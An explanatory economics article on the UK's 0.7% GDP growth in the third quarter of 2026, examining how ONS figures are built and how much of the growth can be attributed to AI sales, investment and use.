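# UK GDP growth of 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026 and the contribution of AI

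## The November 2026 figures and how GDP is measured

The United Kingdom's economy grew by 0.7% between July and September 2026, according to the first official estimate, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) published on 12 November. Growth had been 0.6% in the first quarter and 0.5% in the second, and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, was 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Several news organisations credited artificial intelligence (AI) with part of the rise, and at least one credited investment in AI. But the ONS does not measure AI as a separate industry or type of spending, so nobody can look up how much of the growth came from it.

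Nearly all the growth was in services, which include software, banking, restaurants and schools. Services output rose 0.9%. Production, which is mostly manufacturing and energy, rose 0.1%, and construction fell 0.7%. GDP per head also rose 0.7% in the quarter. Over the year it rose 1.7%, slightly less than GDP because the population had grown.

On current estimates, GDP grew by 0.6%, zero, 0.2% and zero in the four quarters of 2025, so almost all of the 1.9% annual rise took place in 2026. Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce, quoted in Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026), pointed out that GDP had not grown by at least 0.5% for three quarters running since the recovery from the pandemic in 2021-22.

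### Real GDP and gross value added

The 0.7% is growth in real GDP, which leaves out changes in prices. In cash terms the economy grew by 1.4% in the quarter. Prices across the whole economy rose by 0.7%, and the remaining 0.7% is growth in the quantity of goods and services. The ONS also removes regular seasonal effects, such as Christmas shopping or summer holidays, so that one quarter can be compared with the next.

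A software company with sales of £100 may have spent £30 on electricity, rented computing power and outside contractors. Its suppliers count that £30 in their own sales, so adding up every firm's sales would count it twice. Statisticians therefore add up what each firm contributes, called its gross value added (GVA). The software company's GVA is £100 minus £30, or £70. GDP is the total GVA of all producers, plus taxes on products such as VAT, minus subsidies on products.

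### Three ways of measuring GDP

The ONS measures GDP in three ways. The output approach adds up the gross value added (GVA) of every industry. The expenditure approach adds up household and government consumption, investment and exports, then subtracts imports. The income approach adds up the income earned from production, mainly wages and profits. The three should give the same answer, because someone buys everything an industry produces and someone earns the proceeds, but the ONS uses different surveys and tax records for each, so the results differ slightly. For 2025, the estimates of real growth ranged from 1.1% to 1.4%.

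For older quarters, the ONS publishes an average of the three approaches to measuring GDP. For the latest two, it gives priority to output because more of the output data arrive early. Figures on company profits come from the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, about two years late. Response rates have been low for both the household spending survey and the labour force survey, which feeds the estimate of wages. Switching to the average can change the growth figures. In *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026), published on 30 September, the ONS stopped tying the last two quarters of 2025 to output and averaged the three approaches instead. Estimated growth rose from 0.1% to 0.2% for the third quarter and fell from 0.1% to zero for the fourth, although new data came in at the same time.

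While output has priority, the ONS has to adjust the spending and income totals to match it. It tries to keep these "alignment adjustments" within £3 billion in any quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, it added about £2.5 billion to the change in inventories (firms' stocks of goods and materials) on the spending side and £2.9 billion to company profits on the income side. The 0.7% is therefore an output figure, and the ONS adjusted the spending breakdown to match it. At this stage, claims about which industries grew are more reliable than claims about what people and firms spent their money on.

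Even the output figures rest on an assumption that matters for AI. Firms report their turnover (their sales) quickly, but the ONS does not yet have final figures for the inputs they bought. So it uses turnover growth to estimate GVA growth, assuming that each industry still spends the same share of its output on inputs as it did in 2024. Suppose the software company above raises its sales from £100 to £120, with no change in prices. Its inputs came to 30% of sales in 2024, so the method puts them at £36 now and GVA at £84, up 20% from £70. If the company has in fact moved into AI and now spends £50 on rented computing power and other inputs, its GVA is still £70. Only later data on their purchases can show whether UK software firms have changed in this way since 2024.

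### Contributions to growth

News reports often name an industry as the largest contributor to growth. A contribution is the part of GDP growth, in percentage points, that comes from one industry or one type of spending, and the formula is close to

contribution = share of GDP in the previous period × growth rate.

In an invented example, an economy produces £1,000 million in one quarter, including £50 million of software. In the next quarter, software output grows by 4%, to £52 million, and everything else grows from £950 million to £953 million. GDP has risen by £5 million, or 0.5%. Software's contribution to that growth is its 5% share of the economy multiplied by its 4% growth, which is 0.2 percentage points, or two fifths of the total. The rest of the economy contributed the other 0.3 points.

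Financial News' *What UK monthly GDP shows by sector as three-month growth reaches 0.7%* (2026) reports, from the ONS's monthly bulletin, that computer programming and consultancy contributed 0.15 percentage points of the 0.7% growth, or about a fifth. This official industry group contains many AI firms along with ordinary software and IT services firms. It contributed 0.18 points to the growth of services alone, and the ratio of the two contributions implies that services make up a little over four fifths of output. Services grew by 0.9%, so they added about 0.7 points to GDP growth, which accounts for the whole headline figure, while production and construction roughly cancelled each other out.

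An industry's contribution to growth is an accounting measure, and it can overstate or understate how much growth the industry caused. If the software firms had not expanded, some of their new programmers would have produced something in other industries, and the formula does not deduct that output. The formula also leaves out software's effects on other industries. If a law firm handles more cases because of a new program, the increase counts towards the contribution of legal services.

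### Why the months do not add up to the quarter

The ONS also publishes an estimate for each month, based on output alone. GDP grew by 0.4% in July, was unchanged in August and grew by 0.2% in September. These add up to 0.6%, but the quarter grew by 0.7%, mainly because quarterly growth compares the average level of output over three months with the average over the previous three, so it also depends on how output changed during the spring.

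For April, Xinhua's *Britain's GDP up 0.1 pct in May* (2026) gave a fall of 0.1%. The ONS first thought that May had brought a rise of 0.1%, but by September it had lowered this to zero, as Xinhua's *Britain's GDP up 0.4 pct in July* (2026) reported. It moved June the other way, from 0.3% to 0.4%, according to Xinhua's *Britain's GDP up 0.1 pct in August* (2026). With April's output set at 100, the path looks like this:

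| Month (2026) | Growth on the month before | Level of GDP (April = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| April | −0.1% | 100.0 |
| May | 0.0% | 100.0 |
| June | 0.4% | 100.4 |
| July | 0.4% | 100.8 |
| August | 0.0% | 100.8 |
| September | 0.2% | 101.0 |

The average for April to June is 100.13 and the average for July to September is 100.87. The second is 0.73% higher than the first, which rounds to the published 0.7%.

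The difference comes from June's rise, which lifted only one month of the second quarter but all three months of the third. If output had stayed at its June level until the end of September, the ONS would have reported quarterly growth of about 0.3%. July's rise counts in full, adding 0.4 points, while September's counts for only a third of its size because it raised a single month. So more than a third of the growth between the two quarters came from June's increase, and the economy was growing more slowly by the end of the summer than the headline figure suggests. By the same arithmetic, fourth-quarter growth would be about 0.1% if output stayed at its September level.

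It also explains how an industry's output can grow over a quarter even if it falls in the last month. Computer programming output fell by 1.9% in September, Financial News reported, but was still up 4.4% for the quarter.

### "Fastest in two and a half years"

In the Reuters report *UK economy expands by most in 2-1/2 years in Q3*, Suban Abdulla and David Milliken (2026) called the 0.7% growth the strongest in any calendar quarter since the first quarter of 2024. The ONS first put growth in that earlier quarter at 0.6% and then raised it to 0.7%, as Dojan (2024) reported in *UK GDP grows faster than expected at 0.7% in first quarter*. The two quarters therefore match at one decimal place, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in *UK GDP Grows 0.7% in Q3 as Services Outpace Construction*.

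The record also depends on a recent revision and on counting only calendar quarters. From May 2025 until March 2026 the ONS put growth in the first quarter of 2025 at 0.7% as well, and it lowered that figure to 0.6% only in May 2026. Without that revision, the third quarter of 2026 would have been the joint fastest in a year and a half. GDP also grew by 0.7% in the three months to May 2026, on the estimate that the ONS published in July, and Abdulla and Milliken noted that growth on a rolling three-month basis was the fastest since May. Growth of 0.7% is still not a poor result after the previous year, but the quarter was less of a break with the preceding months than the record suggests, and there may have been no sudden jump for AI to explain.

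### AI sales, AI investment and AI use

AI can raise GDP in several ways, which appear in different parts of the accounts. *AI sales* are UK firms' revenue from supplying AI or closely related cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. *AI investment* is spending on assets that firms use to build or run AI, such as servers, data centres and software. *AI use* is the adoption of AI by firms in any industry, which may raise their output per hour.

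A law firm in Leeds might subscribe to an AI tool for reviewing contracts, made by a software company in London. The subscription is an AI sale, and the ONS counts it in the turnover of the computer programming industry. If the software company buys servers to keep up with demand, that is AI investment, which the expenditure approach records under gross fixed capital formation, its heading for spending on lasting assets. Servers made abroad are also imports, which the expenditure approach subtracts, so the purchase itself adds almost nothing to UK GDP, however large it is. If the lawyers then review more contracts in a day, that is AI use, and the gain appears in the output of legal services without being identified as related to AI.

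The categories overlap. When a bank pays a British consultancy to build an AI system that it will run for years, the payment is an AI sale for the consultancy and AI investment for the bank. Adding the two together would count the same money twice.

Early estimates can also overstate how much sales between UK businesses add to GDP. The law firm's subscription is an input, so it reduces the firm's own GVA unless the firm bills more work as a result. If billings do not change, the software company's gain and the law firm's loss largely offset each other, and GDP hardly moves. But the early estimates assume that law firms spend the same share of their output on inputs as in 2024, so they would include the gain and miss the loss. Exports do not have this problem because they add to GDP directly. A surge in domestic AI sales could therefore make a first estimate of growth somewhat too high, at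 least until the ONS has newer figures for what each industry buys.

### What officials and reporters said about AI

Most of the statements that circulated in November trace back to the same few sentences from the ONS, but they are not interchangeable. The ONS bulletin described computer programming and consultancy as the largest driver of GDP growth across 2026 and included a remark about firms in that industry. The ONS's chief economist, Grant Fitzner, made a similar comment to the press, which Reuters reported. Other outlets then used their own wording, including Euronews in *UK economy grows 0.7% in third quarter as AI demand lifts output* (2026) and IBTimes UK in *UK GDP Jumps 0.7% as AI Investment Helps Drive Fastest Quarterly Growth* (2026).

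| Who | What they said about AI | What is supposed to have grown | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS bulletin | Many firms with the largest increases in turnover do work related to AI and cloud computing | Turnover of some firms in one industry | AI sales |
| Grant Fitzner, ONS | "AI linked businesses helped to boost this sector" | One industry | AI sales |
| Abdulla and Milliken, Reuters | "helped by a boost from artificial intelligence" | The whole economy | Not specified |
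| Euronews | Demand for AI and cloud computing rose and lifted output | The whole economy, by way of computer programming | AI sales |
| IBTimes UK headline | AI investment helped drive growth | The whole economy | AI investment |

The ONS was the most careful of these. It described the kind of business that many of the firms with the biggest reported increases are in, but not what they sold. A cloud company may rent its machines to an AI developer or to a supermarket that stores its payroll on them, and its turnover figure includes both kinds of income. The ONS acknowledged that the way it collects data makes the exact impact difficult to quantify. Liz McKeown, its director of economic statistics, had made almost the same observation about the firms to reporters in September, when Xinhua quoted her on the July figures.

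Reuters left both the industry and the firms out of its opening line and wrote only that AI had given the economy a boost. A reader could take that to mean any or all of the three things. Fitzner attributed the quarter's growth to "strong and widespread growth in the services sector", and AI was only one of the items he listed. Xinhua's longer version of his statement also lists companies that lease cars, manage property or deal in intellectual property, along with accountants, employment agencies and car dealerships.

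The IBTimes UK headline departs furthest from its source. Its subheading attributes the growth to strong services activity, "including AI and cloud-related businesses", which is a claim about sales rather than investment. Investment did rise in the third quarter, but the ONS named machinery and transport equipment as the main reasons and did not mention AI in that part of its bulletin. Some of the machinery may well have been computers for AI, but showing that would require spending data rather than software firms' turnover. The Bank of England gives more serious support to the idea that AI spending is holding up the economy. According to Abdulla and Milliken, it attributed part of the economy's strength in 2026 to that spending, but it published this view a week before the third-quarter figures came out.

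Some economists gave rough estimates of the size of the effect. Andrew Wishart of Berenberg Bank, judging by which sectors had grown, said of the August figures that "AI is behind much of the upswing". Salvador (2026), in *UK economy grows 0.1% in August, beating forecasts of a fall*, quoted the remark and then noted that the ONS's industry totals do not separate out AI. Wishart may be right, but the industry totals alone are not enough to establish it. Computer programming supplied about a fifth of third-quarter growth, and not all of that industry is AI. For AI to be behind "much" of the rise, it would also have to account for a good part of the growth in accountancy, leasing, research or law.

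That would be partly a claim about AI use, which none of the statements in the table mentions. If AI did help accountants or lawyers produce more per hour over the summer, the 0.7% already includes that gain as part of the output of their own industries.

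## What industry output shows about AI

Computer programming and consultancy, the industry that the ONS connected with AI, grew by 4.4% between July and September 2026, about six times as fast as the whole economy. However, a different part of the economy, administrative and support services, added most to growth. The ONS listed it first among the contributors from the 14 services subsectors, followed by information and communication, which includes computer programming.

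### Growth by industry in the third quarter

Administrative and support services include car hire firms, employment agencies, travel agents, security companies and cleaners. Their output rose by 4.1%, mainly because rental and leasing rose by 6.6%. Xinhua quoted Grant Fitzner as saying that the leasing was of cars and intellectual property. In the official classification, leasing intellectual property means charging other firms to use patents, trademarks, brand names or franchises, while software licences count as publishing. Rental and leasing also includes firms that rent out computers, so some AI hardware could be in the total, but Fitzner did not connect leasing with AI.

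The table gives a rough contribution for each main group, using the formula from the previous section. The growth rates come from the first estimate of 12 November. The shares of output are 2023 figures from the ONS's *GDP monthly estimate, UK* (2026), adjusted for each group's growth between then and April 2026.

| Group | Growth, third quarter of 2026 | Approximate share of output | Approximate contribution to GDP growth (points) |
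|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative and support services | 4.1% | 5.0% | 0.21 |
| Information and communication | 2.1% | 6.9% | 0.14 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.6% | 8.6% | 0.14 |
| Manufacturing | 0.9% | 8.9% | 0.08 |
| Education | −0.5% | 5.6% | −0.03 |
| Construction | −0.7% | 5.7% | −0.04 |

Computer programming makes up about half of information and communication, so its 4.4% growth contributed about 2.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole subsector's 2.1% growth. The other half, which includes telecoms, broadcasting, film, publishing and data hosting, therefore hardly grew overall. Some of those industries may have grown while others shrank, but there was no general boom across digital businesses.

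Professional services, which include accountants, lawyers, advertising agencies and research laboratories, added about as much to growth as information and communication. Services sold mainly to businesses grew by 1.0%, compared with 0.5% for services sold mainly to consumers. Restaurants, bars and other food services shrank by 1.9%. Growth in AI sales would fit this pattern, since most of the customers are firms, but so would growth in leasing and accountancy.

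Manufacturers of computers, electronics and optical products raised their output by 4.6% and made the largest contribution of the 13 branches of manufacturing. They were already growing in the second quarter. In *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance*, Bruce reported for Reuters in August that their output that quarter was 10.7% higher than a year earlier, and that they had topped the ranking of manufacturing branches for the first time since early 2017. Bruce counted them among the beneficiaries of the AI boom. Some of them may well be, but the branch also makes navigation instruments, measuring equipment and medical scanners, and its output is often volatile. On the first estimate, it fell by 3.5% in October 2025 alone. All of manufacturing added less than a tenth of a percentage point to GDP growth in the third quarter, so this branch probably added a few hundredths at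 most.

Elsewhere in production, mining and quarrying fell by 2.2%, electricity and gas supply by 2.1%, and water and waste services by 1.5%. New construction work fell by 1.6%, and private housebuilding by 4.7%. Across the whole economy, output rose in 13 of 20 subsectors.

### Where AI firms sit in the industry codes

Statisticians give each UK firm a code from the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) according to its main activity. The classification dates from 2007 and has no code for AI. Firms that sell AI, or the equipment and computing power behind it, are spread over several codes.

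| SIC code | Industry | AI businesses that could be there | Other businesses in the same industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Computer programming and consultancy | Developers of AI models and applications, consultancies that install them | Payroll software, games studios, IT support |
| 63 | Information services | Data centres and cloud companies that rent out computing power | Web hosting, web portals, news agencies |
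| 58 | Publishing | Sellers of ready-made software with AI features | Books, newspapers, magazines |
| 72 | Scientific research and development | AI research laboratories | Drug and engineering research |
| 26 | Computers, electronics and optical products | Makers of chips and servers | Navigation instruments, medical scanners |

Each firm is classified by its main activity, so its industry code can leave out much of what it does. An IT consultancy that earns a third of its income from AI projects has all its turnover counted in code 62. A supermarket that employs 200 people to build its own AI system is still classified as a retailer. A cloud company should be in code 63 if hosting is its main business, but in 62 if it earns more from software or consultancy. That would explain how the ONS could mention cloud computing when describing growth in computer programming.

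The ONS cannot say how much of the industry's growth came from AI because its monthly survey collects each firm's total turnover, without a breakdown by product. Officials can see that a firm's turnover has jumped and can find out what kind of business it is in, but they cannot tell whether the extra money came from AI, ordinary cloud storage or a large payroll contract. The ONS plans a separate account for AI. Until that exists, the total for code 62 is the closest available figure in the quarterly accounts.

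### Computer programming in 2025 and 2026

The industry's fast growth began only towards the end of 2025. In the ONS's June 2026 figures, output of the whole information and communication subsector was slightly lower in October 2025 than in June 2025. It rose in each of the next six months and by April 2026 was 4.6% above its October level.

For computer programming itself, the published figures come from different releases, and the ONS has revised some of the periods since.

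| Period | Growth on the previous period | Which estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (one month) | −3.6% | First estimate, 12 December 2025; unchanged in January 2026 |
| November 2025 (one month) | 2.9% | First estimate, January 2026 |
| January to March 2026 | 3.8% | As it stood on 13 August 2026, after the June revisions |
| April to June 2026 | 3.7% | First estimate, 13 August 2026 |
| July to September 2026 | 4.4% | First estimate, 12 November 2026 |

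Computer programming output fell by 3.6% in October, which was enough, given the industry's size, to account for all of that month's 0.1% fall in GDP. Computer programmers told the ONS that they or their customers were waiting for the government's Budget on 26 November. Some also blamed a cyber incident that had stopped production at a large car manufacturer, which suggests that much of the industry's income comes from ordinary corporate customers. In November, output recovered to 0.8% below its September level.

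October's fall in computer programming was probably much smaller than first estimated. The ONS first estimated that information and communication had shrunk by 1.2% that month. In January it put the fall at 0.9%, and by June 2026 its index showed a fall of only about 0.2%. The June release did not give a new figure for computer programming, but if that industry had still been down by 3.6%, the rest of the subsector would have had to grow by more than 3% in one month to make up for it, which is unlikely. The 1.9% fall in computer programming that Financial News reported for September 2026 is also a first estimate for one month, so it is weak evidence that the boom has ended.

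The quarterly figures are more consistent. The industry's output grew by 3.8% in the first quarter, according to Bruce's August report, though the ONS may have first published a different figure in May. It grew by 3.7% in the second quarter, according to the ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026), and by 4.4% in the third. That amounts to growth of about 12% in nine months, while GDP grew by 1.8%. Since the industry makes up a little over 3% of the economy, it contributed about 0.4 of those 1.8 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. This fits the ONS's description of it as the largest driver of growth across 2026.

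Fitzner said computer programming grew in the third quarter at its fastest rate in three years. If that wording is exact, the industry grew at least as fast in some quarter around 2023, when far fewer firms were paying for AI. One quarter of growth above 4% therefore does not establish that something new is happening. Three consecutive quarters of growth close to 4% are better evidence, although all three figures could still be revised.

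### From a firm's turnover to real value added

To estimate the growth of an industry such as computer programming, the ONS starts with its Monthly Business Survey, which asks a sample of firms for their turnover. According to the ONS's *Index of Services, UK* (2026), service industries measured with this survey make up 36% of the economy. For September 2026, 71% of the forms had come back in time, and these covered 87% of the sampled firms' turnover, so the missing forms came mostly from smaller firms. Coverage usually rises to more than 97% as late replies arrive.

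The ONS also uses VAT records for small and medium-sized businesses, but these take longer to arrive. It did not include VAT data for the first quarter of 2026 until 30 September. The estimate for the third quarter therefore used no VAT data for that quarter, which probably makes it less reliable for small, young companies, including many AI start-ups.

The ONS next removes the effect of price changes by dividing turnover by an index of the prices firms charge. If an industry's turnover rises by 5.0% and its prices by 0.6%, its real output has risen by about 4.4%. This step is difficult for AI because a company may keep its subscription at £20 a month while replacing its model with one that can do far more work. Customers then get more for the same money, so the true price has fallen. A price index that misses the improvement will understate the growth in real output.

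Real turnover includes what the firms bought from others. The ONS assumes those purchases stay at their 2024 share of output, so its estimate of value added grows at the same rate as real turnover. The reported 4.4% is therefore the growth of turnover after adjusting for price changes.

In 2023, the latest year in the ONS's June table, purchases made up 49% of output in information and communication, 41% in professional services and 14% in real estate. This share could rise quickly at an AI company, because each question a customer asks uses computing power that the company may have to rent. In the invented example below, an AI company's purchases start at 49% of its sales. Its sales then grow by 30% and its computing bill by 67%, with no change in prices.

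| £ million | Second quarter | Third quarter, actual | Third quarter, with the fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Rented computing power | 3.0 | 5.0 | |
| Other purchases | 1.9 | 2.1 | |
| All purchases | 4.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Value added | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Growth in value added | | 16% | 30% |

The company's value added has grown by 16%, but the ONS's method would give 30%. The method counts part of a data centre's output twice if the company rents the computing power from one in Britain, and counts output from the United States as British if the company rents from an American one.

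For a whole industry, the correct growth rate is

growth in value added = (1 + growth in output) × (1 − new purchases share) ÷ (1 − old purchases share) − 1.

Small changes in the share of output spent on purchases have a large effect on growth in value added. Suppose that computer programming firms spent 49% of their output on purchases in the second quarter and 50% in the third. With output up by 4.4%, their value added would have grown by only about 2.4%. If the share had risen by 0.3 percentage points, to 49.3%, value added would have grown by 3.8%. Third-quarter growth would be affected only if the share changed between the second and third quarters. If the share had already risen by the spring, the error would be in the earlier quarters.

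The third-quarter figure may be too high for this reason, but that is an inference from the method, because nobody yet has figures on purchases for 2025 or 2026. The ONS expects to revise an industry's growth down when it finds that the purchases share has risen, and up when the share has fallen. The share could fall if software companies used AI for work they used to pay outside contractors to do, or bought their own servers instead of renting them. Servers count as investment, and gross value added does not deduct investment or wear and tear, so a company that switched to its own servers would have lower measured purchases even if it spent more on computing than before. I think an overestimate is more likely than an underestimate because cloud bills are growing rapidly, but there isn't enough evidence yet to be sure.

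### How much of the 0.7% the industry can account for

Dividing an industry's contribution to GDP growth by its own growth rate gives its share of the economy. According to the ONS, computer programming grew by 2.9% in November 2025 and added 0.09 percentage points to GDP growth, which implies a share of about 3.1%. At that share, the industry's 4.4% growth in the third quarter of 2026 would have added 0.14 points. Financial News reported a contribution of 0.15 points, which implies a share of 3.4%. This small difference is expected, because the figures are rounded and the industry has been growing faster than the rest of the economy.

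If all the growth in computer programming had come from AI, the industry's AI sales would account for 0.15 percentage points of the 0.7% GDP growth, or about a fifth. Without any growth in the industry, GDP would have risen by a little over half a percent, close to its rate in the second quarter. If only half of the industry's growth came from AI, AI's contribution would be less than 0.08 points.

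This ceiling applies to the industry as a whole, so AI firms within it could have contributed more if other firms were shrinking. For example, the total would still be 0.15 points if AI firms added 0.20 and ordinary software and IT support firms subtracted 0.05, perhaps because their customers were switching to AI.

The ceiling also leaves out AI businesses in other industries. Software publishers, cloud companies and research laboratories belong to either information and communication or professional services, two subsectors that together added about 0.28 points. That upper limit is very generous because it includes all the growth in accountancy, law and advertising, but it excludes hardware manufacturers and other firms that became more productive by using AI.

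Computer programming was growing before the recent boom, so some of its third-quarter growth would probably have happened anyway. The ONS releases used here do not give the industry's growth rates for the years before 2025, but they show that the wider information and communication subsector grew by 5.9% in 2022, 6.3% in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024, an average of about 1.4% a quarter. If computer programming normally grew at the same pace, 3.0 percentage points of its 4.4% growth were unusual, and these added about 0.10 points to GDP growth.

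The normal pace for computer programming could have been faster. It makes up about half of the subsector, so if it had supplied all of the subsector's growth in those years, it would have grown by about 2.8% a quarter.

| Assumed normal growth per quarter | Unusual growth in the third quarter | Contribution of the unusual part to GDP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 0.15 |
| 1.4%, the same as the whole subsector | 3.0% | 0.10 |
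| 2.8%, if the industry supplied all of the subsector's growth | 1.6% | 0.05 |

A reasonable range for the unusual part is therefore 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points, or between a fourteenth and a seventh of the quarter's growth. This range is not a direct estimate of AI's contribution. Some firms were already selling AI in 2023 and 2024, so the normal rate includes some AI sales, and some of the unusual growth may have come from other software and cloud services.

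Computer programming also accounts for little of the rise in GDP growth from 0.5% in the second quarter to 0.7% in the third. It added about 0.12 percentage points to growth in the second quarter and 0.15 in the third, a difference of 0.03. Administrative and support services made a much larger difference. On the ONS's August estimate, they shrank by 0.9% in the second quarter, taking about 0.05 points off growth, and in the third they added about 0.21. That change of roughly a quarter of a point is larger than the whole rise in GDP growth. The ONS has since raised its estimate of second-quarter services growth from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. The second-quarter fall came mainly from office support and security firms, and the third-quarter rise mainly from leasing.

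## What spending in the quarter shows about AI investment

The spending figures are a more direct test of the IBTimes UK headline, which credited AI investment for the growth. Business investment growth slowed to 0.4% between July and September 2026, from 1.8% in the previous quarter, while GDP growth picked up.

### Spending by type

Gross fixed capital formation (GFCF), which covers lasting assets bought by firms, government and households, grew by 1.7%. The ONS named GFCF and household consumption as the main reasons GDP grew. The contributions below are estimates based on the share of GDP that each type of spending makes up.

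| Type of spending | Growth, third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Approximate share of GDP | Approximate contribution to GDP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 0.6% | 1.8% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Government consumption | 0.6% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.12 |
| GFCF | 1.7% | 4.1% | 20% | 0.33 |
| *of which business investment* | 0.4% | 3.0% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Exports | 1.6% | 5.0% | 30% | 0.48 |
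| Imports (subtracted) | 1.8% | 4.1% | 31% | −0.56 |

The shares for household consumption and GFCF come from ONS figures for the end of 2025, as listed in Trading Economics' *United Kingdom Business Investment YoY*. Business investment has averaged about 10% of GDP since 2018, according to Financial News' *Why did UK business investment rise 1.8% in the second quarter?* (2026). The shares for government consumption and exports are round numbers, and the import share is the export share plus the trade deficit of 1.3% of GDP. The main types of spending contributed about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth in total, so the rest, including inventories and valuables such as gold, must have roughly cancelled out.

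Households spent more on transport and housing, neither of which has an obvious connection with AI. The rise in government consumption came mainly from public administration, defence and health. Imports rose faster than exports, so trade subtracted between 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points from growth, whether exports are assumed to be 25%, 30% or 35% of GDP.

Services exports grew by 1.1%, mainly because of financial services and other business services, according to the ONS. If British AI companies had sold much more abroad, exports of computer services should have risen, but the ONS did not name them as a main reason for the growth. This is only weak evidence against an AI export boom, because one survey supplies about half of the data on services trade, and the ONS is using forecasts in place of that survey in its first estimates until early 2027. A sudden rise in AI exports over the summer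 might not appear until later releases.

### Why total investment grew faster than business investment

Most of the quarter's rise in investment came from spending that business investment leaves out: housing, capital spending by central and local government, and some costs of buying and selling assets, such as legal fees and stamp duty. Trading Economics' *gross fixed capital formation* put total fixed investment at £137.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Adding the 4.1% annual increase gives about £143 billion a year later, so the 1.7% quarterly rise was worth about £2.4 billion. Business investment was around £71 billion, and its 0.4% rise was worth £0.3 billion. The other £2.1 billion came from the excluded categories, which together must have grown by about 3%.

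The ONS did not name the buyers in its bulletin, but it said GFCF grew mainly because of "other machinery and equipment" and transport equipment. Housing and legal fees were therefore not the main source of the growth. Either the government bought much of the equipment, or businesses bought it and cut back on other assets.

Government purchases seem more likely to explain most of the gap. Government investment had fallen by 2.9% in the second quarter, so a return to its previous level would have meant a rise of 3% in the third. The asset groups also allow for this explanation, since new weapons systems count as investment and the ONS (2017) included weapons under other machinery in its guide to the investment figures. This can be checked in the dataset by sector and asset that the ONS released alongside the bulletin.

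The table shows where AI investment would appear. The AI examples are additions to the ONS's own.

| Asset group | What it includes | AI investment that could be there |
|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | Cars, trailers, ships, trains, aircraft | None directly |
| Information and communications technology (ICT) equipment | Computers, telephones, telecoms equipment | Servers and networking equipment |
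| Other machinery and equipment | Engines, turbines, ovens, farm machinery, weapons | Generators and cooling equipment for data centres |
| Other buildings and structures | Offices, factories, schools, hospitals | Data centre buildings |
| Intellectual property products | Software, databases, research, mineral exploration, films | AI software and research |

Taken literally, "other machinery and equipment" excludes computers, but the ONS usually publishes ICT equipment and other machinery as one group, so the bulletin may have used the shorter name for both. Even the full breakdown would not separate spending on AI servers from spending on a supermarket's new tills. The MTA, a trade association for manufacturing technology firms, made the same point about the second-quarter figures.

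Investment in transport equipment has more ordinary explanations. A leasing company that buys cars to rent out is investing in transport equipment, and leasing was one of the fastest-growing industries in the quarter. Aircraft can also affect the figure, and the ONS uses customs records of aircraft imports and exports to estimate it.

Sales of existing assets can also move business and government investment in opposite directions, because both are measured as purchases minus disposals. In 2005 a public corporation, which counts as a business in these figures, transferred its nuclear reactors to a government agency. The ONS valued the reactors at minus £15.6 billion because they were near the end of their lives and would be expensive to dismantle. Although nothing new was built, the transfer caused a sharp rise in recorded business investment and a sharp fall in government investment.

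Early figures for government investment are also unreliable. The ONS first estimated that government investment grew by 1.3% in the second quarter of 2026, then revised this to a fall of 2.9% seven weeks later. Similar revisions could remove some of the strong third-quarter growth in GFCF.

### How an imported server affects GDP

Suppose a data centre company in Slough buys £100 million of servers made in Taiwan. Investment and imports both rise by £100 million, and the expenditure approach subtracts imports, so GDP does not change. It subtracts them because the investment figure includes the servers even though nobody in Britain made them. If a British distributor buys the servers for £100 million and sells them to the company for £104 million, the £4 million margin adds to GDP because the distributor provided a service.

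A new data centre also needs a building, technicians and software, and much of that work takes place in Britain. In this invented project, the company spends £160 million in total.

| £ million | Counted as investment | Imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Building work | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Installation and testing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Software from a British firm | 15 | 3 | 12 |
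| Total | 160 | 111 | 49 |

Investment rises by £160 million but GDP by only £49 million, or 31% of the spending. The builders import some steel and electrical equipment, and the software firm rents some computing power from abroad.

The servers begin to add to GDP when the company sells their computing power. If customers pay £40 million a year and the company spends £12 million on electricity and other inputs, its gross value added is £28 million a year, or £7 million a quarter. As explained earlier, AI sales like these may add less to GDP if the customers are British firms. Sales can continue for years after the investment and can rise in a quarter when nobody buys servers.

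The purchase price adds nothing to GDP in either quarter if the servers arrive in September but the distributor does not deliver them to the company until October. The third-quarter accounts show £100 million more imports and £100 million more inventories. In the fourth quarter, investment rises by £100 million and inventories fall by the same amount.

But the purchase can distort the early data. Customs records capture the import quickly, while the buyer may report the investment to the ONS late. Until then, the raw spending data include the import but not the investment, so GDP measured by spending looks £100 million too low.

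Goods imports grew by 1.6% in the third quarter, and the ONS named machinery and transport equipment as a main reason, along with chemicals. The machinery and transport category includes computers and chips, so the rise could reflect AI investment, but it also includes cars and aircraft. Household transport spending and car leasing were both rising, so cars are at least as good an explanation. Even if AI servers caused the rise, most of their cost went to foreign producers and did not raise UK GDP in the quarter.

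Growth in British building work would be better evidence of a direct boost, but new construction work fell in the third quarter, according to the output figures. Private housing accounted for the largest part of the fall, so data centre construction may have grown, but not by enough to raise the total.

Software and research are harder to assess. When a bank's own engineers build an AI system that the bank will use for years, the ONS counts their work as investment, and most of it adds directly to GDP. The ONS estimates the value of in-house software with a model based on an annual survey of pay. Its survey data on business research end in 2024. The early figures are therefore least reliable for the kinds of AI investment that probably involve the most work done in the UK.

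The ONS raised its estimate of business investment in the first quarter of 2026 by 2.1%. Financial News' *UK business investment rises 0.4% in third quarter, slowing from 1.8%* (2026) attributes this to a large upward revision to intellectual property products. The ONS did not link the revision to AI, and this category also includes drug research and mineral exploration.

### Adjustments to the spending figures

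The ONS uses two kinds of adjustment to make the spending figures match output. A balancing adjustment changes one type of spending for which the data are weak. An alignment adjustment covers the remaining difference, and the ONS includes it in inventories although it does not represent measured stocks of goods.

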